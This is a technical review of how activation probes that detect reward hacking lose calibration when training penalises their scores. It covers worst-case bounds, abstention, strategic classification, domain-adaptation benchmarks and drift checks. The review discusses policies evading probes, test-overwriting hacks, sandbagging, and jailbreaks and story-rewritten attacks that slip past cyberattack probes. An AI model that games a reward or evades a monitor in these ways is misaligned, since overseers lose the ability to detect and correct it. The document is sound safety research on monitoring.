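An adversarial shift is the most damaging one in some set of possible shifts, while a performative shift is the change that using the probe actually causes. The performative shift can be much milder than the adversarial one, because training maximises reward, and doing so may conflict only a little with the probe's accuracy.

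The running example shows how large the difference can be. Before training, undetected hacks are 2% of rollouts. When the only reward is a penalty of 3τ for each flagged rollout, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the old one, and undetected hacks rise to 2.5%. The worst policy at the same distance would put all of its movement into undetected hacks. Their new share q then solves

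q · log(q / 0.02) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.98) = KL,

which gives 15.5%.

That figure is a guaranteed limit for every policy within 0.19 nats, because sorting responses into undetected hacks and everything else can't increase the KL divergence. Calculating it requires no new labels, only the measured divergence and an accurate estimate of the old share. The guarantee assumes that the text determines the label and that a frozen model computes the activations, so that the same text always gets the same score. It weakens quickly as the divergence grows. The limit is 43% at 1 nat and reaches 100% at 3.9 nats. The 500-token responses in the earlier importance-weighting example were already past 3.9 nats.

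A team that understood how the policy responds could plan for that response instead of the worst case. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people choose among a few actions by weighing benefits against drawbacks, and that the predictor affects the data only through those choices. In its main example, employers hire workers who score above a threshold on a skill test. The threshold changes how many workers acquire the skill, but skilled workers' scores keep the same distribution. This is a label shift, and Bracale and colleagues learn its size by trying several thresholds and recording the share of workers who acquire the skill at each one.

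For a policy, the actions could be honest work and each known kind of hack. A team could then do short training runs against several versions of a probe and measure how the share of rollouts in each category changes with the probe. This would work as long as the distribution of activations within each category stayed the same, so it would fail if the policy found an entirely new kind of hack.

### Preparing for the worst base rate

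Distributionally robust fitting trains one classifier to do as well as possible under the worst shift in a chosen set. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, use it for changes in how common each class is. For a probe with an average loss of L₁ on hacks and L₀ on honest rollouts, the method minimises the largest value of

ρ · L₁ + (1 − ρ) · L₀

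over all base rates ρ within a KL divergence r of the old one. With an old base rate of 20% and r = 0.1, the allowed rates run from about 5% to 40%.

The method was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary network had an average error rate of about 24%, but its error on some classes was as high as 80%, so an adversary could raise the average well above 24% by making those classes more common. Robust fitting reduced the error under such shifts by about 2.5 percentage points on validation images. It worked best with r = 0.1 and became unstable at larger values. The chosen r didn't correspond to the amount of shift that the trained network could withstand.

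Robust fitting limits the average loss, but no fixed set of probabilities can be calibrated at every base rate unless the probe is perfect. Suppose the probe in the running example gives one probability to flagged rollouts and another to the rest. The worst base rate in the allowed range is then 40%, so the robust solution is the probe calibrated for 40%. If the true rate is 5%, that probe gives flagged rollouts a 92% chance of being hacks, when the correct figure is 49%.

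The guarantee also assumes that p(h | y) stays fixed, and a penalty on the probe's score violates that assumption. When the assumption holds, the team can usually estimate the new base rate from unlabelled rollouts and correct for it directly. Robust fitting is therefore most useful when the base rate jumps before the team has collected enough rollouts to estimate it.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar rollouts

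A probe could instead abstain on rollouts that its training data don't cover. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method with guarantees for any new inputs, including ones that an adversary chooses with full knowledge of the classifier. The method bounds the share of new inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and the share of inputs from the training distribution on which it abstains.

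The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier to the labelled old inputs.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with it on the old inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, then search again among the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when no such classifier disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

The method assumes that some classifier of this type labels every old and new input correctly. If the fitted classifier were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted inputs, the search could find this correct classifier as a rival, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

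An experiment with handwritten letters shows why unlabelled new inputs are essential here. Goldwasser and colleagues built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, which learns from the training data alone when to abstain, misclassified 77% of the images it accepted. A simple version of the new method, which trains a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, kept both errors and needless abstentions low. The second classifier can detect thousands of near-copies as a group, even though each one looks normal on its own. The same could be true of the outputs of a policy that keeps writing one hack the probe misses.

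The guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. It depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is, which is 4,097 for a linear probe on 4,096 numbers. With n labelled inputs, n unlabelled ones and a failure probability of δ, the abstention rate on old-style inputs is at most

ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n,

and the error rate on new inputs is at most 2ε. To bring ε down to 0.05, a team would need about 260 million labelled rollouts. The coding runs of Wong and colleagues produced about 100,000 rollouts each, labelled or not. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable in general.

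Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a better rate by putting a price α on each abstention, where a mistake costs 1. The expected cost per new input is then at most

α · TV + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. By this formula, about 4 million labelled rollouts would reduce the second term to 0.05. The first term comes from the shift itself. In the log-normal model used earlier for importance weights, the TV between whole responses is 0.52 at 1 nat and 0.89 at 5 nats. The TV between activations may be smaller, but a probe could still have to abstain on most of the policy's responses.

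Kalai and Kanade suggest passing abstentions to people or to a more expensive model. If a probe abstained on half of 100,000 rollouts and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take more than 4,000 hours. A more expensive model would be faster, but it may miss the same cases as the probe. The trainers could also drop these rollouts from the update, but then the policy would learn nothing from unfamiliar honest solutions. If they instead used the rollouts and reviewed them later, the review would not undo the update, although the team could return to an earlier checkpoint.

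Even unlimited review would not help if p(y | h) changes, because the method assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. In the running example with a penalty and an extra reward for hacks, the chance that an unflagged rollout is a hack rises from 2.6% to 16%. If the activation shows only whether the probe flags a rollout, every activation has been seen before, so there is no basis for abstaining. Using the whole text as the input would solve this when the text determines the label, but text classifiers are far more flexible than linear probes and would need even more data.

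If the best available classifier is wrong on up to a fraction η of both old and new inputs, no method can guarantee keeping both the error rate and the abstention rate below √(η/8). For η = 6%, the running example's error rate before training, that limit is 8.7%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose a coarser guarantee that holds for new inputs from any distribution. Their algorithms either reject the entire set of new inputs or accept it and return a classifier with a low error rate on it. If the distribution has not changed from training, the algorithms must accept with high probability.

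One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates. If all the moments up to some degree match, it fits a polynomial to the old labels and accepts. An activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8 million products of two coordinates and about 12 trillion products of four. The efficient algorithms also need the old inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. There is little reason to expect this of a model's activations on programming problems.

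A team can't drop that requirement. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, without assumptions about the old distribution, judging whole batches is computationally as hard as deciding which individual inputs to reject. An efficient method for linear classifiers would also solve a famous open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears if, before seeing the new inputs, the learner can request labels for any points it chooses. But a probe's inputs are activation vectors, which a team can label only by judging the texts that produced them, and an arbitrary vector of 4,096 numbers has no such text.

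The earlier tests are also too strict for a policy in training, since they can reject a batch after a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept total variation distances up to about the target error rate. For a target of 5%, that tolerance is still far below the distance of 0.52 that the log-normal model gives at 1 nat.

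Acceptance also does not always mean that the error rate is low. When no classifier is perfect, the error rate is guaranteed only to be at most a multiple of λ plus a small margin, where λ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier could achieve on the old and new data. The 2023 paper proves that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. If the policy has found hacks whose activations look like those of honest code, λ is large, but the unlabelled activations may look normal. The test can then accept the batch even though the bound is too loose to be useful.

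### When changing the score has a known cost

Strategic classification assumes that evading a classifier has a cost. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" changes its input whenever the benefit of a better verdict exceeds the cost of the change. The Jury knows this cost and can allow for it in advance.

Suppose a team wants to flag every rollout with a raw score above 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The penalty for a flag is 3 points, and lowering the raw score by one unit reduces the policy's task reward by 1.5 points. The policy will then lower a score by at most 2 units, so the team sets its threshold at −2. Moving a rollout below this threshold to avoid a flag increases the policy's total reward only if the rollout would otherwise have scored below 0. The team gets the classification it originally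 wanted, but the policy has to give up some task reward to avoid flags on honest rollouts that would have scored between −2 and 0.

But if lowering the score really costs only 0.75 points per unit, the policy can lower it by 4 units, and the probe will miss hacks it would originally have scored as high as 0.88. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that for many kinds of cost, even a small error in the estimate can make the classifier useless in the worst case. It recommends preparing for the worst cost in a plausible range, as does *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021). Knowing the cost may not be enough either. Hardt and colleagues find efficient methods for some cost functions but show that the general problem is NP-hard. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a learnable type of classifier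 can become unlearnable once people respond to it, even with very simple costs.

Trainers can discourage the policy from changing its responses by setting a KL penalty, but this penalty depends on how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does, not on how much the response lowers the probe's score. If the reference model already writes low-scoring hacks fairly often, the policy can switch to them with little penalty. Nobody knows how large the penalty will be for hacks that have not yet appeared. Keeping the probe's weights secret wouldn't help much, because Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, and a penalty based on the probe exposes the policy to those decisions at every update.

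Hardt and colleagues want the classifier to recover the label of the original input, before the Contestant changed it, whereas a probe should label the policy's current rollouts. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true label. A policy that stops hacking and solves the problem has improved, so the probe should score its new rollouts as honest. A method that treats every fall in the score as gaming would penalise the behaviour that the trainers want.

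The most practical idea in this literature is to rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, a program that stops overwriting its tests is no longer a test-overwriting hack. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) proves that classifiers based on the causes of the label have bounded error as the distribution changes, whereas those that use spurious correlations encourage gaming. The Countdown probe had partly learned a style of reasoning that could easily accompany a wrong answer. Logistic regression uses whatever features separate the classes in its calibration set, whether causal or spurious.

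## How well has domain adaptation worked on real shifts?

Worst-case guarantees need far more labelled data than a training run can supply, so a team has to judge the corrections by how well they have worked so far. Domain adaptation methods use labelled old data, called the source, to fit a classifier to unlabelled new data, called the target. They have worked well on simulated label shifts but unevenly on real shifts, and hardly anyone has tried them on activation probes.

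### Simulated label shifts

To simulate a label shift, researchers resample a labelled test set so that some classes become common and others rare. The images within each class stay the same, so the label-shift assumption holds exactly. Alexandari and colleagues did this with several image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They drew the new class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. In Zhang's example with α = 0.1, one class of ten supplies 44% of the images and several others supply almost none.

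Which estimator was more accurate depended on calibration. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, expectation maximisation (EM) on raw scores had about nine times the squared error of the regularised confusion-matrix method. Temperature scaling alone barely helped, but temperature scaling with an added offset for each class reduced EM's error by a factor of 36, to a quarter of the other method's.

Zhang's incremental estimator starts from the images the classifier is most confident about. With the same kind of offsets and 2,500 calibration images, its squared error was about two thirds of EM's at α = 0.1 and less than a third at α = 10. But at α = 10, where the shift is mild, EM was barely better than counting the classifier's predicted labels without correction.

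In experiments by Alexandari and colleagues, the prior-odds correction raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at α = 0.1, 2.1 at α = 1 and 0.8 at α = 10. They also tested a network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, raising the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. There the correction added 3.7 points after calibration with offsets, but only 1.6 on raw scores. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 24 points at α = 0.1 and still 21 at the milder shift of α = 10, so most of it probably came from something other than the change in class shares.

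Zhang found less benefit from correcting the classifier, which raised accuracy slightly at α = 0.1 and made no significant difference under milder shifts. At α = 0.1, average recall across classes fell significantly because the corrected classifier missed more cases of the rare classes.

Recall can fall like this even when the corrected probabilities are right. In the running example, once hacking has dropped to 2%, even a flagged rollout has only a 27% chance of being a hack. A team that acts only on probabilities above 0.5 would then stop acting on any rollout, and its recall would fall from 90% to zero. The team could fix this by lowering its cutoff. Accuracy and recall at a fixed cutoff are therefore poor tests of a correction meant to fix probabilities. Neither paper reports calibration on the shifted data, and Alexandari and colleagues measured calibration error only on the unshifted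 test set.

### When the classes also change

In practice, when class proportions change, the examples within each class usually change at least slightly too. *RLSbench* tests this combination on 14 image, text and tabular datasets that come in several versions, such as satellite photographs from different years. It also resamples the target data to change the class proportions, which gives 560 source-target pairs.

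The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on the source, before and after the prior-odds correction, which uses class shares estimated by the regularised confusion-matrix method. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged over shifts in the class shares from none to severe.

| Task | What else changes | Plain | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Different articles | 86.8 | 89.1 |
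| Income | Later years | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Hospital readmission | Later years | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| Land use from satellites | Later years | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted or newly collected photographs | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| DomainNet | Photographs to sketches, paintings and clip art | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| Office-Home | Product photographs to art, clip art and everyday photographs | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| VisDA | Computer-generated to real images | 53.4 | 52.1 |
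| *Average of all 11 image tasks* | | 68.9 | 69.0 |

The correction helped on eight of the eleven image tasks, usually by less than a point, but hurt on the three where the images change style completely, so almost none of the gain remains on average. It did best on comments and tables, where it added 1.4 to 2.6 points. The three comment and table tasks have yes-or-no answers, as a probe's task does, and their classes probably changed less than photographs do when they become sketches.

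The same experiments tested methods that adapt the whole network to the unlabelled target data. Without a correction for class shares, these methods often beat plain training when the shares stayed the same. Under the most severe shifts, all but one did worse than plain training. *RLSbench* resamples the target data during training to balance the network's predicted labels, then applies the prior-odds correction at the end. Adding these two steps often recovered 2 to 10 points under large shifts and lost less than half a point when the shares hadn't changed. With both steps, the best method on images averaged 74.1%, about five points above plain training with the correction. On toxic comments, no method beat corrected plain training by more than 0.2 points.

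### New hospitals, cameras and countries

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested adaptation on shifts that occur in real use, such as applying a tumour detector to slides from a new hospital or an animal classifier to pictures from new camera traps. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight such datasets and compared three families of methods with plain training.

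One family of methods aligns features, either by training against a second network (DANN) or by matching the features' means and covariances across the two sets (CORAL). In the second, self-training, the network predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and is then trained on those predictions. The third first trains the network on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words.

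Adaptation had a higher average score than plain training in only five of the 35 combinations of method and dataset. One was a 0.3-point lead on toxic comments, well within the noise, and the other four came from two methods on two image datasets. Feature alignment scored lower than plain training in all 12 of its comparisons. Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results, because the same implementations, except for CORAL, beat plain training on a standard test of the shift from photographs to sketches.

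| Dataset and measure | Plain | Best adaptation | True labels for the unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, average accuracy | 82.0 | 91.4 | not tested |
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Animals, F1 score averaged over species | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy for the worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Product reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile of users | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

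The last column shows how much the missing labels would have helped. On land use, the best method using unlabelled photographs gained 3 points, while training with labels for the same photographs would have gained 24. The successes also relied on data augmentation, which makes random changes to an image that don't affect its label. Augmentation alone raised the accuracy of plain training on tumours from 70.8% to 82.0%. Activations have no established equivalent, because nobody knows in advance which changes to a vector of 4,096 numbers would preserve a label such as "this is a hack".

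All these methods have settings that a team without target labels can't tune by checking target accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues tuned them on a labelled validation set from a third distribution, such as another hospital. *RLSbench* used held-out source data. Picking the stopping point with target labels instead changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, which is as large as many of the disputed gains. Papers that tune on the target may therefore report improvements that a team without target labels couldn't reproduce.

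### Recalibrating scores from language models

The benchmarks so far measure accuracy and similar scores, which can improve while probabilities get worse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measures the probabilities themselves, but for language-model judges rather than probes. Each judge states the probability that another model's answer is correct. The tasks came from eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to another, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

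In the 448 main transfers, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.414 on the target domain, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the source domain often made them worse, with what the study calls a harm rate of 0.34. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the target domain had a harm rate of 0.09.

Of the two standard corrections for reusing source labels, importance weighting made no difference on the natural transfers, and EM correction for label shift made results worse. Afrin and Shihab checked that their weighting code worked on artificial shifts, and traced its failure on real ones to the weights, which they estimated from the words in each question. Mathematics problems and coding tasks may have too little in common for old examples of one to substitute for examples of the other.

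This was a harsh test for EM. It had only 16 unlabelled scores to estimate the new base rate from, and even 16 true labels would leave a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. EM also assumes that correct outputs get the same distribution of scores in both tasks, and there is little reason to expect that of mathematics answers and summaries. A training run would give EM thousands of rollouts on a single task. Still, the comparison with 16 labels is discouraging for anyone hoping to recalibrate without labels.

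No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether label-shift correction or importance weighting restores the calibration of an activation probe. The evidence on probes covers ranking and error rates at a fixed threshold.

### Long prompts, conversations and disguised attacks

For the most thorough test under realistic shifts, Kramár and colleagues at Google trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. They then tested the probes on short requests placed within up to about a million tokens of code.

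The table gives error rates in per cent, with each probe's threshold fixed on validation data. "Rolling attention" is the probe the team selected for further experiments, and the last column gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when instructed to classify the prompt.

| | Linear, averaged | Attention | Rolling attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
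| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 20.7 |

A linear probe that averages over all tokens misses nearly every long attack, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over a million tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still averages and fails in much the same way. The rolling version averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. One probe that instead kept the highest single-token score missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

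Better architecture solved the problem of prompt length, as did training on long prompts, though at 22 times the training cost. Varied training data probably also helped the probes avoid flagging harmless security questions, which look a lot like attacks. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of new such questions, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Neither remedy was enough for conversations or disguised attacks. Although the training data included multi-turn attacks, the selected probe missed a quarter of the new ones, three times its miss rate on short prompts. It caught most known jailbreaks, standard tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed more than four in ten.

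The team trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the test loss by a median of 0.003, while switching from the plain linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by about 0.04. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, but finding it would have required test labels. Sending the roughly 8% of prompts with middling probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

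### Moving probes between datasets

Probes can fail completely on a new dataset. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fitted linear probes for deception on Llama-3.3-70B and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. An experimenter later ran three of its datasets through five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and fitted a probe on each dataset. The mean AUROC was about 0.9 on held-out examples from the same dataset and 0.47, no better than chance, on the other two.

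Probes fitted on role-play had AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, so deceptive answers mostly scored below honest ones. Reversing the scores would produce a useful probe, but a team needs labels to know to reverse them. The role-play was free dialogue and the sandbagging was multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned the format along with the deception.

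The source of the training text may matter too. Teams often fit a probe on text that the monitored model did not write, because natural examples of bad behaviour are hard to collect. Kirch and colleagues (2025) studied this practice for eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

Perfect transfer can be just as uninformative. In *Rift* (2026), probes fitted on lies about one subject, such as history, had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about two other subjects. All the lies followed the same template, and the paper concedes that the probes may have learned the template. Milder changes also do little damage to probes. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe predicted a model's mistakes better, on average, than the model's own confidence did after changes to the vocabulary, distracting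 text and amount of interfering information.

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, come closest to directly testing domain adaptation on activation probes. Their probes use Gemma-3-4B's activations just before it answers a question to predict whether the answer will be wrong. They used nine medical question datasets and five reading comprehension datasets. The model's error rate ranged from 6% to 72% across the medical datasets, so the base rate changed along with the questions, much as in *RLSbench*.

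Probes fitted on one medical collection averaged an AUROC of 0.624 on that collection and 0.558 on the others. For reading comprehension, the figures were 0.759 and 0.709. Fitting one probe on eight medical collections and testing it on the ninth gave 0.627, almost as good as a probe fitted on the ninth itself. On one collection, whose test set had only eight errors, the probe fitted on the other collections scored 0.83 and the one fitted on local labels scored 0.48, so a small labelled sample from the target collection can be worse than a larger one from other collections.

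Using fewer features helped more. When Jafar and colleagues kept 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each activation, choosing those that separated right from wrong answers most consistently across collections, the medical AUROC rose to 0.689. But 250 numbers chosen at random gave 0.678, so most of the gain came from having fewer weights to fit, not from finding features that transfer. Only 11% of the selected features had the same sign in all eight source collections. The rest were associated with errors in some collections and correct answers in others, and reweighting the base rate cannot correct this.

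They then tried CORAL on the activations, using just under 100 unlabelled questions from each target. With one way of selecting features, this raised the medical AUROC from 0.657 to 0.691, but average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, fell from 0.440 to 0.427. CORAL made results on reading comprehension worse. Alignment therefore helped about as much as choosing different features would have, which requires no target data. Probes transferred between medical questions and reading comprehension did no better than chance.

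Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had more success by choosing directions in activation space instead of individual activation values. They restricted probes on Llama-3.1-8B to a small subset of the principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. These probes transferred to three new deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets.

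The right subset of components is hard to find. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether they suggested a general contrast between honesty and deception. Probes on the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the ideal probe on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Keeping the largest components is not enough. In the medical tests of Jafar and colleagues, 250 principal components gave an AUROC of 0.641, below the random selection.

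*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shows that how well a truthfulness probe transfers to new data depends closely on its direction. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes predicts only moderately well how one will do on the other's data, but a version that accounts for how activations vary in each direction predicts it almost perfectly. A team can't use this to predict transfer to unlabelled rollouts, because the comparison needs a second probe fitted on the new data, which requires labels.

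### Which of these shifts resemble a training run?

Simulated label shift is the right model for a run only if the reward depends only on the label, as in Countdown, and the policy keeps its variety of right and wrong answers. *RLSbench* is more realistic because the base rate and the appearance of the classes change together. Its results suggest that the prior-odds correction is worth trying while hacks and honest rollouts still look roughly the same as before, but risky once the policy's style has changed.

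Moving to a new hospital or deception dataset is in one way a harsher shift than reinforcement learning, because a run usually keeps the same prompts, task and answer format, and each policy is an edited copy of the one before. On Countdown, the old probe's AUROC was only 0.03 below that of a refitted probe, compared with a drop to chance between deception datasets. A probe will therefore probably lose less ranking accuracy in an ordinary run than the cross-dataset results suggest.

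In another way, the benchmarks are too easy. A penalty on the probe's score during training favours the hacks that the probe misses, whereas the new hospital was chosen without regard to the tumour detector's mistakes. The closest test is the set of cyberattacks rewritten as stories, where the probe that handled million-token prompts missed 42% of the attacks. Even that test only weakly imitates training, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack in a single attempt, while a policy can adjust to a probe over hundreds of updates.

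Long prompts are relevant here because responses can also get longer during reinforcement learning. If a team fits an averaging probe on short rollouts, the probe could miss more cases later simply because the incriminating passage makes up less of the text. The team could solve that problem with a better probe architecture but not with a base-rate correction.

Most of these benchmarks also keep the network fixed and change only its inputs. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) instead moved probes between six language models. It runs the same 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and finds the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other. On tasks about properties of the input, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model. Because each sentence's activations in one model are paired with the same sentence's activations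 in the other, the method avoids the risk of aligning old hacks with new honest code. A team could do the same with replayed transcripts and two checkpoints of one run, which should differ much less than models from different companies. This would correct only for changed weights, and Alpman's results again measure ranking, not calibration.

A typical domain adaptation benchmark tests a single abrupt shift to a target domain with no labels. In a reinforcement learning run, the shift builds up over hundreds of steps, and the team can pause at any step to label some rollouts. The results on land use and on language-model judges both suggest that these labels would help more than a better method for using unlabelled data.

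## How can drift be detected during a run, and how many labels does a repair need?

Trusted labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a team can monitor the plentiful unlabelled data from a training run to decide when it needs more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, suggests measuring every 25 to 50 steps how far the model's general behaviour has drifted from the base model, and at every checkpoint how far its activations have moved. These measurements can detect a change, but the team still needs labels to check whether the probe's probabilities are right.

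### What unlabelled checks catch and miss

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a probe's scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the shares of old and current rollouts that score below any given value. With 1,000 independent rollouts in each set, a gap above about 6 percentage points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

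This test can raise a false alarm. When the only reward in the running example was a penalty of 3τ per flag, the share of rollouts flagged fell from 22% to 1.4%, but the probe stayed calibrated. The test can also miss a serious problem. Suppose instead that the reward adds 2τ for every hack and subtracts 1.68τ for every flag. The hack rate rises from 20% to 34%, and the share of unflagged rollouts that are hacks rises from 2.6% to 16%. But the probe still flags 22% of rollouts, because the extra hacks add as many flags as the penalty removes. If the probe gives only two scores, their distribution hasn't changed, so no test on the scores could detect the shift, however many rollouts the team collected.

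Tests on whole activations raise too many alarms, because almost any training changes activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to avoid harmful answers, using a reward computed on a frozen copy of the model. The direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one rotated by about 50 degrees. The original probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.87 before training, so the rotation alone was not a good reason to discard it.

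An impossible base-rate estimate, such as a negative hack rate, is stronger evidence because it rules out a pure label shift. But a plausible estimate does little to confirm one. In the example above, counting flags would give the old hack rate of 20%. A stricter check is to repeat the estimate at several thresholds, which should all give the same base rate under label shift. In the earlier case with an extra reward of 2τ and a penalty of 3τ, the usual threshold gave an estimate of 2.3%. With the earlier bell-curve scores, the stricter threshold that originally caught 47% of hacks would give 7.3%. With 1,000 rollouts, that gap is more than five standard errors, if the old error rates are known exactly. Neither estimate is close to the true 21.9%, but their disagreement shows that the change is not a pure label shift. The check would still miss a new kind of hack whose scores were distributed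 like those of honest rollouts, because the estimate at every threshold would count those hacks as honest.

Disagreement between two probes puts a lower bound on their combined error under any shift. If they classify 10% of rollouts differently, one of them must be wrong on each of those rollouts, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both probes can make the same mistake. For example, two probes fitted on the same labelled rollouts are likely to miss the same new hack.

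A fourth kind of check estimates accuracy from confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. The method uses old labelled data to pick a confidence threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on new, unlabelled data as the share of cases above the same threshold. In the paper's experiments on image and other benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

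The method fails when the classifier becomes confidently wrong, as the Countdown probe did when it supplied the whole reward. By the end of run B, that probe's average score was 0.99, so at least 90% of answers must have scored above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the method would have estimated the probe's accuracy at 90% or more, even though fewer than one in five answers were correct.

### Replaying old transcripts

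Replaying the old labelled transcripts through the current checkpoint requires no new labels and shows what the changed weights have done to the probe.

Fel and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained to combine given numbers into a target. They instructed the model not to open a file containing the target. A probe recognised attempts to open the file, and its score lowered the reward. On replayed transcripts from the original model, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and on permitted actions) started at 0.98. After 150 updates, it was 0.87 to 0.90 when the score affected only the reward, and 0.57 when gradients also flowed through the score.

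Replays can help identify how a probe has been damaged. If all the raw scores have moved by the same amount, the probe needs a new intercept. If they have also spread out or bunched together, it needs a new slope too. If the AUROC has dropped, the probe's direction no longer separates the classes as well as it did. But replays contain only old behaviour. In Wong and colleagues' biography experiment, the probe missed most of the hacks that emerged during the run, and finding them would have required labels on current rollouts.

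### Three repairs, from smallest to largest

The smallest repair changes only the intercept. The team draws an audit sample, which is a set of current rollouts with trusted labels, and keeps each rollout's raw score zᵢ. It then finds the constant c for which the corrected scores add up to the number of hacks in the sample:

Σ σ(zᵢ + c) = number of hacks found.

A new intercept fully repairs a label shift if the probe was calibrated beforehand. It also works when training has raised the log-odds of a hack by the same amount at every activation, as happens when a hack earns a fixed bonus. The same repair works when a change in the weights moves every score equally. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes something close to this. When a frozen probe supplied the training loss, the scores of harmful and benign answers both fell below its threshold, but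 the two classes remained separable. A new intercept might have made the frozen probe useful again as a monitor, though the experimenters did not test this.

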